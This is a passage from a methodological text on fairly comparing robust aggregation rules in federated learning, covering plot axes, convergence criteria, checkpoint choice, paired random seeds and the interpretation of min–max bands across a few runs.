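Which rule looks faster depends on the curve's horizontal axis. Suppose averaging and a geometric median that uses three messages per device per round both reach 80% accuracy after 200 rounds, and devices train once per round under either rule.

| Horizontal axis | Question it answers | Averaging | Geometric median |
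|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | How much does the model improve each time the server updates it? | 200 | 200 |
| Messages per device, or oracle calls | How much communication does training need? | 200 | 600 |
| Gradient computations | How much work do the devices do? | 200 rounds' worth | 200 rounds' worth |
| Wall-clock time | How long does the user wait? | 3.9 hours | 5.0 hours |

The times in the last row assume 60 seconds of local training per round and 10 seconds per message, so a round takes 70 seconds with averaging and 90 with the geometric median. If training took 5 seconds and each message 30, a round would take 35 seconds with averaging and 95 with the geometric median, or 2.7 times as long. The difference in waiting time depends on the network and the devices as well as the rule.

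Counting messages is enough only when they are all the same size. In experiments by Li and colleagues, devices sent about a tenth of the entries of each vector, while one competing method occasionally sends a whole vector. Counting bytes is fairer in such a case.

Counting gradient computations instead of rounds can also reverse a ranking. In the variance-reduced method of Li and colleagues, each device computes two gradients on every batch, one at the new parameters and one at the previous ones. If this method needed 60 rounds and the basic one needed 100, each device would still compute more gradients with the variance-reduced method, 120 instead of 100.

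A method can also reduce communication by having the server do more computation. In one method by Gaucher and colleagues, the server uses a proxy for the overall loss, computed from a small dataset or a trusted device, to solve an optimisation problem in each round. This reduces the number of rounds, but a plot against rounds or messages leaves out the added computation. The server can save some of that computation by solving the problem only approximately, because corruption limits the final accuracy anyway.

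Sometimes the choice of axis makes no difference. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier of Connect-4 positions with ten workers, two of them corrupted. The optimisation took 15.4 seconds with averaging and 15.3 with either the trimmed mean or the median. These rules need one message per worker in each round, and their extra computation on the server was negligible.

### A schedule tied to rounds

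If the learning rate follows a schedule, plotting results against messages instead of rounds does not make a comparison at equal communication fair. Suppose the schedule was tuned for averaging over about 2,000 rounds, with a rate that starts at 0.1 and halves every 500 rounds. After 1,800 messages, averaging is at round 1,800 and its learning rate is 0.0125. The geometric median, at three messages per round, is only at round 600, so its rate is still 0.05.

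Accuracy often rises soon after a reduction in the learning rate, because smaller steps leave less noise in the parameters. At 1,800 messages, averaging has had three reductions and the geometric median only one, so part of the gap between their curves may come from the schedule. The rescaled plot cannot show how large that part is.

A simple correction is to reduce the rate every 167 rounds, so that the geometric median also has three reductions by round 600. But it takes only a third as many steps at each rate, so a higher starting rate or later reductions might suit it better. A fair comparison with equal resources therefore requires retuning the starting rate and the size and timing of the reductions for 600 rounds, with as many trials as averaging had.

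This requires new runs, because the result a third of the way through a long run can differ from that of a short run planned for that length. The original curves can still be used to compare the rules at equal rounds, which shows what happens when a team replaces the rule and has the capacity to send the extra messages.

### Runs that have not converged

If a run is still improving when its budget ends, the experimenter can report the accuracy it reached within the budget, such as "after 3,000 messages the rule had reached 78%, including a gain of 1.5 points over the last 300". This can be enough for a user with the same budget, but it does not establish the rule's final accuracy, which is why the geometric median's ConvNet result was inconclusive.

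It is tempting to estimate the floor from the curve. If the part of the error above the floor shrinks by the same factor in each interval, three equally spaced errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are enough:

floor = e₃ − (e₂ − e₃)² / ((e₁ − e₂) − (e₂ − e₃)).

Errors of 30%, 24% and 21% give an estimated floor of 18%. If the last error were 20.5% or 21.5%, the estimate would be 15.6% or 19.7%, so a half-point change in one measurement moves it by about two points. Reducing the learning rate between measurements also breaks the formula's assumption, so training for longer usually gives better evidence than extrapolating.

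To prevent a favourable choice of stopping point, the experimenter should define convergence before the main runs. Pillutla and colleagues did so for the geometric median's own calculation, which ended after three passes or when the relative improvement fell to 10⁻⁶. They give no such threshold for training. One might read:

*A run has converged if, after the last reduction in the learning rate, its average validation accuracy over 100 rounds is less than 0.2 points above the average over the previous 100 rounds. Runs that do not meet this condition by round 3,000 are unfinished.*

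The convergence threshold must suit the noise in measured accuracy. If accuracy fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of one point and the experimenter measures it every ten rounds, the difference between two 100-round averages has a standard deviation of √(2/10) = 0.45 points. Chance would then often decide whether a run met the criterion. Measuring every round reduces this standard deviation to 0.14 points. Even so, a rule that gains 0.1 points per 100 rounds would count as converged, although at that pace it could gain another two points over 2,000 rounds. Continuing a few "converged" runs for twice as long can help detect such slow gains.

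Diverged runs need a separate label, because more training won't fix them. Averaging diverged in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so they left it out of their plot of the log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes. They gave its final value in a table instead (20.2, against about 0.63 for the robust rules). When a failed rule does not fit on a plot, a note and a final value keep readers from mistaking the omission for missing data.

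### Time to a target accuracy

Speed is often reported as the number of rounds a rule needs to reach a target, but some runs may never reach it. In this invented example, each rule has five runs of at most 300 rounds and the target is 80%:

| | Rule P | Rule R |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to the target | 100, 120, and three runs that did not reach it | 150, 160, 170, 180, 190 |
| Average of the successful runs | 110 | 170 |
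| Median of all runs | more than 300 | 170 |
| Rounds spent per success | 560 | 170 |

The average of the successful runs makes Rule P look faster because it leaves out the three failures. The median of all five runs includes them without inventing times for them. The last row is the total number of rounds, including 900 in failed runs, divided by the number of successes. It estimates how many rounds a user would need on average to reach the target if they train for up to 300 rounds and start again after each failure. A report should always state how many runs reached the target, and a plot of the share that had reached it by each round gives the most complete information.

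A run that misses the target might have reached it with more iterations, but not if the rule's error floor is above the target. In that case, the time to target is infinite, and the failure reflects the rule's final error instead of its speed. In Li and colleagues' theory, the bound on the squared length of the gradient has a floor of 32κζ², where ζ² limits the spread of the honest gradients, so they calculate the number of rounds only for targets of at least 64κζ². An experimenter can choose two or three targets in advance, including one that both rules should be able to reach.

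If a single evaluation above 80% counts as reaching an 80% target, a rule that fluctuates around 78% may pass by luck. Requiring the average of five successive evaluations to reach 80% makes this much less likely.

### Which checkpoint to report

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. When accuracy fluctuates, the choice of checkpoint can decide which rule appears better. Suppose a stable rule has test accuracies of 78, 79, 80, 80 and 80% at five checkpoints, and an unstable one has 84, 70, 83, 72 and 76%. Validation accuracy is highest at the fourth checkpoint for the stable rule and at the third for the unstable one. The unstable rule appears better at these checkpoints, with 83% against 80%, but the stable rule appears better at the final checkpoint, with 80% against 76%.

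| Reported accuracy | Stable rule | Unstable rule | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 80% | 76% | the model when training stops at the planned round |
| Average of the last three | 80% | 77% | a typical model from late in training |
| Selected by validation accuracy | 80% | 83% | the model that a team with validation data would keep |
| Maximum on the test data | 80% | 84% | the best model in hindsight |

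Final accuracy is easy to interpret, but it depends on a single round, which may be unlucky. Averaging accuracy over a window of late rounds reduces this chance variation, provided that the experimenter chooses the window in advance and places it after the last reduction in the learning rate. Averaging the model's parameters rather than its accuracies creates a different model, whose accuracy may be higher.

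The unstable rule's 83% is a legitimate result if the server has trusted validation data and can go back to an earlier model. A server without such data would probably have to use the final model, which scores 76%. Neither server could select the 84% checkpoint, because that requires the test labels.

Convergence theorems also differ in which model they cover. Gaucher and colleagues' bound for gradient descent applies to the last model, while their bound for the method with a stand-in loss applies to an average of the parameters from all rounds, weighted towards later rounds. Li and colleagues' bound applies to a model drawn at random from the whole run. None of these bounds applies specifically to the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy.

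Reporting the maximum, as Mitra and colleagues did, biases the comparison towards the rule whose accuracy fluctuates more. For 100 independent values from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If two rules fluctuate around 80% with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 points, their expected maxima are 81.3% and 85.0%. The less stable rule appears to lead by almost four points, although the two are equally accurate on average. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of this false lead but does not remove it.

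Successive checkpoints are similar, which reduces this lead but does not necessarily remove it. If the 100 values contained only as much variation as ten independent values, the expected maximum would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The two rules would then score 80.8% and 83.1%, still a difference of 2.3 points.

Comparing the rules at equal communication can add to the bias. If the experimenter evaluates the model after every round, 300 messages per device give averaging 300 chances at a high score and the geometric median 100. If the scores are independent, the expected maximum is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for 300 evaluations and 2.5 for 100. Evaluating both rules at the same number of checkpoints removes this advantage.

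Reporting the maximum accuracy across checkpoints can also hide a collapse. In the Connect-4 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the starting model had 66.8% accuracy. Training with averaging reduced this to 26.8%, while the trimmed mean raised it to 75.1%. If the starting model counted as a checkpoint, averaging's maximum would be at least 66.8%, and the trimmed mean's lead would shrink from 48 points to about eight at most. Wang and colleagues report the final model's accuracy, so the failure is visible.

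## Should both rules be run on the same seeds?

An experimenter with five runs per rule can use the same five seeds for both rules or ten different ones. With shared (paired) seeds, the experimenter subtracts one rule's result from the other's for each seed and averages the differences. If a seed that is lucky for averaging is also lucky for the robust rule, much of the luck cancels out. Pairing needs no extra runs and is usually the better choice. It helps more when the seed correlation r, the correlation across seeds between the two rules' results, is higher. With only three seeds and a low r, a paired analysis can be less precise than an unpaired one.

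### What changes from run to run

A seed can also determine how the data is split among devices, as it did in a federated experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025). Which devices are corrupted and what hardware is used can change the result too.

| Source of variation | How it can affect a run |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | training starts from a different point |
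| Data order | different examples share a batch |
| Split of data among devices | a rare class may end up on one device or on ten |
| Devices sampled in each round | the realised corruption rate changes |
| Corrupted devices | they may hold a lot of data or very little |
| The attack's random choices | random noise pushes the model in a different direction |
| Hardware | rounding errors differ |

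Hardware matters because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + (−10¹⁷ + 1) gives 0. Programmers can often remove this variation. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), doing so for one network added 1% to the training time.

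In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several of these sources on five tasks: two with images, two with text, and one that predicts how strongly protein fragments bind to molecules of the immune system. For each source, they trained with 200 seeds while keeping everything else fixed. To measure the effect of the data, they sampled new training sets with replacement from the available examples and tested each model on the examples left out of its training set.

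This resampling of the data was the largest source of variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, the choice of settings caused as much variance as the initial weights.

None of the five tasks involved a federation, so these measurements don't show how much the split among devices or the choice of corrupted devices matters. Researchers also disagree about the smaller sources of variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites two studies in which initial weights mattered more than data order, and notes that Bouthillier and colleagues found the opposite.

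Such disagreements may arise partly because the sources of randomness interact. In the medical study, the standard deviation across data splits was 0.012 with one batch order and 0.031 with another, though three splits are too few for a reliable estimate. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) warns that the measured effect of one source can depend on whether the experimenter fixes or varies the others.

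### Which sources to vary for which claim

| Claim | Sources to vary | Sources to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule protects these six hospitals if hospital 3 fails | initial weights, data order, sampled devices, the attack's random choices | split of data, corrupted device |
| The rule protects these six hospitals if any one of them fails | the same, and the corrupted device | split of data |
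| The rule protects federations of this kind | all of the above, and the split of data | the task and the model |

For the second claim, the experimenter can let each of the six hospitals fail in turn and report all six results. That is impractical with 1,000 devices, so each seed should draw a new set of corrupted devices, and both rules should be run with that set.

Reusing one corrupted set in every run makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the robust rule's true advantage varies between corrupted sets with a standard deviation of 1 point, and other sources of randomness independently add noise, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, to each difference between the rules. With five seeds and five corrupted sets, the average difference has a standard deviation of √((1 + 1)/5) = 0.63 points. With five seeds and one corrupted set, it is √(1 + 1/5) = 1.10 points, and adding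 seeds cannot bring it below 1 point.

The five differences would not reveal this problem, because they vary only through the other sources of variation. Their spread suggests an uncertainty of √(1/5) = 0.45 points, which is reasonable for that particular corrupted set but less than half the true uncertainty for corrupted sets in general.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured a similar effect for single methods. When they tuned once and varied only the initial weights, adding runs soon stopped making the average more precise. Even on the task where this worked best, the average ended up about as precise as one from two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning. Varying every source of variation except the tuning made the average as precise as one from between two and 100 such runs, depending on the task, with no extra training. Two rules tested under the same fixed conditions share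 some of the resulting error, which cancels in their difference. The remaining error comes from conditions that help one rule more than the other.

### How pairing reduces the variance

Let A and B be the two rules' results on one seed, with standard deviations σA and σB across seeds. The variance of their difference is

σA² + σB² − 2 × (covariance of A and B).

The covariance equals rσAσB, by the definition of correlation. Different seeds give independent differences, so averaging n of them divides the variance by n:

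paired seeds: (σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)/n

separate seeds: (σA² + σB²)/n

Suppose each rule is run n = 5 times, both standard deviations are 1 point, and the correlation between the two rules' results on the same seed is r = 0.8. With paired seeds, the variance of the average difference is (1 + 1 − 1.6)/5 = 0.08, so its standard error is 0.28 points. With separate seeds, the variance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the standard error is 0.63 points. Reaching 0.28 with separate seeds would take 25 runs per rule. In general, when the standard deviations are equal, separate seeds require 1/(1 − r) times as many runs as paired seeds for the same standard error.

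An appendix to the paper by Bouthillier and colleagues gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σA + σB. In this example that would be 2 points, but the correct value is √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The standard deviation of a difference equals σA + σB only if r = −1. The main text correctly adds the variances.

Pairing helps less when one rule is much more variable than the other. If averaging under attack has a standard deviation of 3 points, the robust rule has one of 1 point, and r is still 0.8, pairing reduces the variance of one difference from 10 to 10 − 4.8 = 5.2, a 48% reduction compared with 80% in the previous example. If r is negative, pairing increases the variance.

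Using the same seeds helps only if the experimenter also analyses the differences seed by seed. Palit ran each version of a defence on the same five seeds but reported only the mean and standard deviation for each version. The attacker's hidden trigger succeeded in 42.8% of cases (standard deviation 5.9 points) when the defence used three kinds of evidence about the devices' updates, and in 47.0% (4.3 points) when it used only one. The standard error of the difference between these means is 3.2 points if the two versions' results are uncorrelated across seeds, but 1.6 points if their correlation is 0.8. The five differences would have shown which figure is closer.

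### The price with few seeds

A smaller variance does not guarantee a narrower confidence interval, because the experimenter must estimate the variance from the runs themselves. A standard 95% interval extends on each side of the average difference by t times the estimated standard error. The multiplier t is larger when there are fewer degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the runs provide about the spread. An analysis of n paired differences has n − 1 degrees of freedom, half the 2n − 2 available from two separate groups of n runs.

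If both rules have the same standard deviation σ, the typical half-widths are

paired: t(n − 1) × σ × √(2(1 − r)/n)

separate: t(2n − 2) × σ × √(2/n).

The paired interval is therefore narrower only if r is greater than 1 − (t(2n − 2)/t(n − 1))².

| Seeds per rule | t for paired seeds | t for separate seeds | r needed for pairing to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.776 | 1 − (2.776/4.303)² = 0.58 |
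| 5 | 2.776 | 2.306 | 1 − (2.306/2.776)² = 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.101 | 1 − (2.101/2.262)² = 0.14 |

With three seeds, σ = 1 point and r = 0.8, the typical half-width is 1.57 points for the paired interval and 2.27 for the separate one. If r = 0, the paired half-width grows to 3.51 points, 55% larger than the separate one. With ten seeds and r = 0, it is only 8% larger.

Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to pair when in doubt, because at worst it does no harm. When r = 0, pairing leaves the variance unchanged, but it can widen a t interval from three seeds. Their advice nearly holds for intervals at the 29 runs they recommend for their own test, where pairing helps once the correlation exceeds about 0.04.

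An experimenter can't safely choose between the two analyses by looking at r in the same few runs. If five seeds give an observed correlation of 0.8, the usual approximate 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99. Choosing whichever analysis gives the narrower interval would also make the result look too certain. The experimenter should choose the analysis in advance, using a pilot study or earlier experiments with similar rules.

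If there is no such evidence and only three seeds can be run, a cautious option is to share the seeds but analyse the results as if they were separate. When r is positive, the resulting interval is wider than necessary but does not understate the uncertainty.

The list of seeds should also be fixed in advance, so that nobody can keep adding seeds until the difference looks favourable. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, uses a pool of three seeds for its multi-seed comparisons and adds four more for the main ones, all chosen beforehand.

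### Keeping the random numbers aligned

Giving both programs the same seed does not ensure that they make the same random choices. A pseudorandom generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from its seed, and many programs take all their random numbers from one such sequence. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain that once one disease simulation uses a number that the other does not, the two use later numbers for different purposes and are no longer properly paired.

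The same thing can happen with bucketing, which groups updates at random before aggregating them:

| Random number | Use with averaging | Use with bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | devices for round 1 | devices for round 1 |
| 2nd | batch order in round 1 | batch order in round 1 |
| 3rd | devices for round 2 | groups of updates in round 1 |
| 4th | batch order in round 2 | devices for round 2 |

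From round 2 on, the two rules train on different devices. Each rule's average result is still correct, but most of the correlation between their results may be lost without any warning to the experimenter.

The remedy is to use a separate random stream for each source of randomness. Klein and colleagues start each kind of decision's stream from the run's seed plus a number derived from the decision's name. They also move each stream to a fixed position at every time step and give each simulated person a fixed place in the list of random numbers, so an extra draw in one place can't affect the others. In some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold.

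In federated learning, the batch order on device 17 in round 40 should depend only on the run's seed, the device number and the round number. The order then stays the same even if a different number of devices took part earlier or the aggregation rule used random numbers. The corrupted set and the attack's noise also need their own random number streams.

Some software makes this separation difficult. Bouthillier and colleagues used a version of PyTorch, a widely used training library, that had one global random number generator. They seeded it before creating the initial weights and again for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. To check their programs, they ran each of five seeds five times for each source of variation, and also interrupted and resumed training after every pass over the data. These tests uncovered many bugs.

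Two other checks take little effort. The first is to record the sampled devices, the corrupted set and the batch order under both rules and compare the records. The second is to run averaging with an added step that draws a random number and ignores it. If the random streams are separate, this should give exactly the same model as ordinary averaging. If the models differ, repeating ordinary averaging with the same seed shows whether the hardware alone could explain the difference.

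Both rules should also run on the same type of hardware with the same software. Bouthillier and colleagues found that different models of graphics processor and different versions of PyTorch changed the results. If averaging always ran on one processor model and the robust rule always ran on another, pairing the seeds would not remove the effect of the processor.

### Why the correlation may be low anyway

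The two rules' models diverge even when their random numbers are perfectly aligned. The rules produce different models after the first round, so in the second round the same device computes different gradients, even though it uses the same batches in the same order. These small differences can grow quickly. Jordan cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights made the final models' predictions disagree as much as using entirely different seeds did. Jordan reproduced the result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

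Jordan's main experiment gives another reason to expect a low r after long training. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths and divided the test images into two halves. After four passes over the data, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes, the best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. By then, seeds differed in accuracy almost entirely because of which test images each network happened to get right. Two rules run on the same seeds can have correlated accuracies in this case only if their models tend to get the same difficult images right.

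These experiments did not include attacks or separate devices. Jordan found that runs do differ in quality when training is unstable, as it may be under attack. In a federation, some random choices also affect both rules throughout training. For example, if a seed puts nearly all examples of a rare class on two devices, that class may be hard to learn under both rules, however much their models have diverged.

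Suppose the data split changes both rules' results by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while everything else adds independent variation of 0.6 points to each. Each rule's standard deviation is then √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 point, and the correlation between their results is r = 0.64/1 = 0.64. If the experimenter uses the same split in every run, r falls to zero and each rule's standard deviation falls to 0.6 points. The variance of one paired difference is 0.72 in both designs. In this example, varying the split therefore does not reduce precision, provided that the experimenter pairs the seeds, and it supports a claim about more than one split.

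An uneven split may harm the median more than the mean, and using the same split for both rules does not cancel that extra harm. Even so, the data are probably the most valuable source of variation to share between rules, because Bouthillier and colleagues found that they caused the most variation. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) also recommends comparing two methods on the same data splits and seeds.

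### What correlations have researchers measured?

The clearest measurements come from an economic simulation in Sharma (2025), *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. The study compared a government that could set taxes with one that could also pay everyone a basic income. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds for each of three government goals.

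| Government's goal | r for economic output per person | r for inequality of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| High output and low inequality | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Low inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 |

These correlations were high enough for pairing to change the conclusions. When the government pursued both goals, basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, and the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018. Across the three goals and four outcomes, four of the 12 paired intervals excluded zero (one barely), but none of the unpaired intervals did.

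Sharma suggests that each seed led the government towards one of a few types of economic policy, and that adding a basic income caused only small adjustments within that type. For output per person, the typical difference between runs with and without a basic income on the same seed was 6% to 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality it was 53% to 67%, which is consistent with the lower correlations.

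The study covers one economic simulator and one kind of change, as Sharma acknowledges. Replacing the aggregation rule can have a much larger effect, especially when averaging fails under attack. If every run of averaging ends at the accuracy of random guessing, its results hardly vary, so pairing can remove almost no seed-related variation shared with the other rule. Pairing is most useful when both rules train successfully and their accuracy differs by a point or two.

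No one seems to have published correlations between aggregation rules' results across seeds, but two other studies give indirect evidence. In Palit's federated experiment, the three versions of the defence had average accuracies of 62.33%, 62.36% and 62.24%, each with a standard deviation of about 2 points over the same five seeds. If the results were independent and the true accuracies equal, three such averages would fall this close together only about once in 200 times. The seeds therefore probably affected all three versions in much the same way. This fits the idea that shared data splits raise the correlation, r, because each of Palit's seeds also changed how the data was split among the devices. However, the three versions differed only in the evidence available to the defence, which is a smaller change than replacing the mean with a median.

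The other study suggests the opposite. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, trained a small model to recognise waste in photographs, using the same four seeds for several sets of training images. They scored each model from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for the average score had a half-width of 0.029 with real photographs alone and 0.040 with added pictures of isolated objects. If the two sets of results were uncorrelated, the interval for their difference would have a half-width of about √(0.029² + 0.040²) = 0.049. The published half-width for the difference is 0.059, which suggests that r was not positive.

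The same calculation gives a wider interval than we would expect if the paired results were uncorrelated in five of the six comparisons whose intervals appear in the text. Four seeds are too few to estimate r well, and the six comparisons share some of their runs, but the results show no sign of a high correlation. All the models started from the same pretrained weights and used the same division of the real photographs, so the seed controlled little that could have a lasting effect on both models in a pair. Behbahani and colleagues note that matching seed numbers did not make the runs identical, because the training images differed.

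Anyone comparing aggregation rules on paired seeds can add to this evidence by reporting the standard deviation of the differences, σD, along with σA and σB. Readers can then calculate

r = (σA² + σB² − σD²)/(2σAσB).

For example, if the two rules' results have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 points and their differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, then r = (1.00 + 1.44 − 0.81)/2.4 = 0.68. Sharing a seed does not change how much each rule's results vary on their own, so σA and σB are enough to estimate the precision that separate seeds would have given. This requires no extra runs, although *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of industrial simulations, says that the only way to find out how much shared random numbers help is to repeat the runs without them.

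## What do the minimum and maximum of a few runs show?

Readers can calculate r only if a paper reports the standard deviations or the individual results. Some papers give neither and instead plot a min–max band, which spans the lowest to the highest result across repeated runs. Pillutla and colleagues, for example, shaded this band for their five runs. The band shows how far apart the runs were, but what readers can infer from it about future runs or the difference between two rules depends heavily on the number of runs.

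### Four intervals from the same five runs

Suppose that five runs of one rule reach accuracies of 77, 79, 80, 81 and 83% (invented figures). The mean is 80%, and the standard deviation of the sample is

s = √((3² + 1² + 0² + 1² + 3²)/(5 − 1)) = √5 = 2.24 points.

The standard error is s/√5, which is 1.00 point here. For five runs, the t multiplier is 2.776, so the 95% confidence interval is 80 ± 2.8%.

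| Interval | Result | What it describes | Effect of adding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max band | 77.0–83.0% | the lowest and highest results so far | it widens or stays the same |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 77.8–82.2% | how much single runs typically vary | its width settles near the true spread |
| Mean ± one standard error | 79.0–81.0% | how precisely the runs locate the mean | it shrinks towards zero |
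| 95% confidence interval | 77.2–82.8% | the true means that are compatible with the runs | it shrinks towards zero |

The standard-error bar looks the most precise, although it comes from the same five numbers. It is a confidence interval with a low confidence level that depends on the number of runs. The level is 58% for three runs, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, and 63% for five. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting standard errors for this reason.

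An interval can also be too narrow because it uses the multiplier 1.96, which is correct only for a very large number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives a formula with this multiplier for its confidence intervals. For the five invented runs, the formula would give 78.0–82.0%. If results are normally distributed, intervals calculated this way from five runs contain the true mean about 88% of the time instead of 95%.

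The caption needs to name the interval, because readers interpret error bars in different ways. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 27% of students mentioned standard deviations, 6% standard errors and 2% confidence intervals, while 25% said that error bars show a range. Experienced readers can't tell the intervals apart by sight either. In the example, the band and the confidence interval differ by only 0.2 points at each end.

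### What a band is likely to contain

If the runs are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, two probabilities follow without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

One is the chance that the band contains the population median, the value that half of all possible runs would exceed. Each run has a probability of 1/2 of landing above it. The band misses the median only if all n runs land above it or all n land below it, and each of these has probability (1/2)ⁿ. The band therefore contains the median with probability

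1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 75% for three runs and 93.75% for five.

The chance that the band contains the next run is lower. Among the n existing runs and the next one, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the highest and equally likely to be the lowest. The next run falls outside the band only if it is the highest or the lowest, which has probability 2/(n + 1). It falls inside with probability

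(n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is 50% for three runs and 67% for five. A sixth run therefore sets a new minimum or maximum one time in three. Raising the probability to 95% takes 39 runs.

Accuracy measured on a finite test set is not continuous, so two runs can tie. Ties don't lower either probability as long as a result equal to the minimum or maximum counts as inside the band.

Both figures are averages over many repetitions of the experiment, and a particular band may contain a much smaller share of possible runs. About 19% of five-run bands contain less than half. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a tolerance interval for readers who care about the spread of individual runs. Such an interval is meant to contain a stated share of possible runs with a stated confidence. A min–max band needs 46 runs to contain at least 90% of possible runs with 95% confidence. With five runs,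 the confidence is 8%.

The first probability concerns the median, but the line drawn inside a band usually shows the mean. Suppose that 95% of runs reach about 80% accuracy and the other 5% collapse to 10%. The true mean is about 76.5%. There is a 77% chance that none of five runs collapses, in which case the band lies close to 80% and misses the true mean.

### Why more runs give a wider band

An extra run can widen the band between the minimum and maximum but never narrow it. For normally distributed results with standard deviation σ, the average widths are as follows.

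| Runs | Contains the median | Contains the next run | Average width of the band | Average width of a 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 1.69σ | 4.40σ |
| 5 | 93.75% | 67% | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% | 3.08σ | 1.39σ |

With five runs, the band and the confidence interval have almost the same average width, but this is a coincidence. Treating the band as a confidence interval makes a reader far too confident with three runs and too cautious with ten.

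Bands from different numbers of runs are not comparable. If one rule has ten runs and another has three, the first band will be 82% wider on average even when the rules are equally variable. To make them comparable, an experimenter can calculate the range of every set of three runs among the ten and average these ranges.

Readers can also use the table to estimate σ from older plots. If the results are roughly normal, σ is roughly the width of a five-run band divided by 2.33. In the example, this gives 6/2.33 = 2.6 points, compared with s = 2.24. Neither figure is reliable with so few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found by simulation that the standard deviation of five normal values is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low.

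### Overlap and separation

Two bands are completely separate if every run of one rule beats every run of the other. Suppose the two rules produce the same distribution of results and all the runs are independent. With three runs each, any of the 20 possible sets of three runs is equally likely to contain the three highest results. In two of these sets, all three runs belong to the same rule, so the probability of complete separation is 2/20, or 10%. With five runs each, there are 252 possible sets of five, and the probability is 2/252, or about 0.8%.

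Complete separation is therefore weak evidence of a difference with three runs and fairly strong evidence with five. The evidence is weaker if an experimenter looks for separation in many cells. In a sweep with 12 independent cells and three runs per rule in each, two equal rules would separate completely in at least one cell 72% of the time.

"Equal" here means equal in both spread and typical accuracy. If one rule always scores exactly the median of a second, more variable rule, their bands separate whenever all the variable rule's runs fall on the same side of that score, which happens 25% of the time with three runs and 6.25% with five. Comparisons under attack can come close to this case because one rule may be much less stable than the other.

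Two groups of runs can have nearly separate confidence intervals even when they use the same algorithm. Colas and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with the same program in two groups of five runs, each run with a different seed. The groups' 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and a standard test found a significant difference between them.

Overlapping bands do not show that two rules are equal. Suppose each rule's results are normal with standard deviation σ, and the true difference between the rules is 2σ. With three runs of each, the better rule's minimum is on average 0.31σ above the other rule's maximum. With ten runs, the minimum is on average 1.08σ below the maximum, so the bands usually overlap. Ten runs are still much better evidence of the difference, because its standard error is only 0.45σ.

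A rule of thumb about overlapping bars applies only to the kind of bar it was derived for. For two separate groups of at least ten measurements with similar standard errors, *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* says the means must differ by about three standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Bars of one standard error each way must then have a gap of about one standard error between them. Min–max bands have no such rule, because their width is the range of the runs, not a multiple of the standard error.

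A band also leaves out which results belong to the same seed. In this invented example, the robust rule has the same five results in both cases, but in a different order:

| Seed | Averaging | Robust rule, case A | Robust rule, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| 2 | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| 3 | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 83% | 84% | 80% |

In both cases, the bands are 77–83% for averaging and 78–84% for the robust rule, and the average difference is one point. In case A, the robust rule scores one point higher than averaging on every seed. In case B, the differences range from −3 to +7 points, so the average could easily be due to chance. Only the paired differences distinguish the two cases.

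### Bands on learning curves

On a learning curve, the plotting program finds the minimum and maximum separately at each round. The edges can therefore join points from different runs, as with these three invented ones:

| | Round 100 | Round 200 | Round 300 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60% | 75% | 78% | 71.0% |
| Run 2 | 70% | 65% | 79% | 71.3% |
| Run 3 | 72% | 76% | 68% | 72.0% |
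| Lower edge | 60% | 65% | 68% | 64.3% |
| Upper edge | 72% | 76% | 79% | 75.7% |

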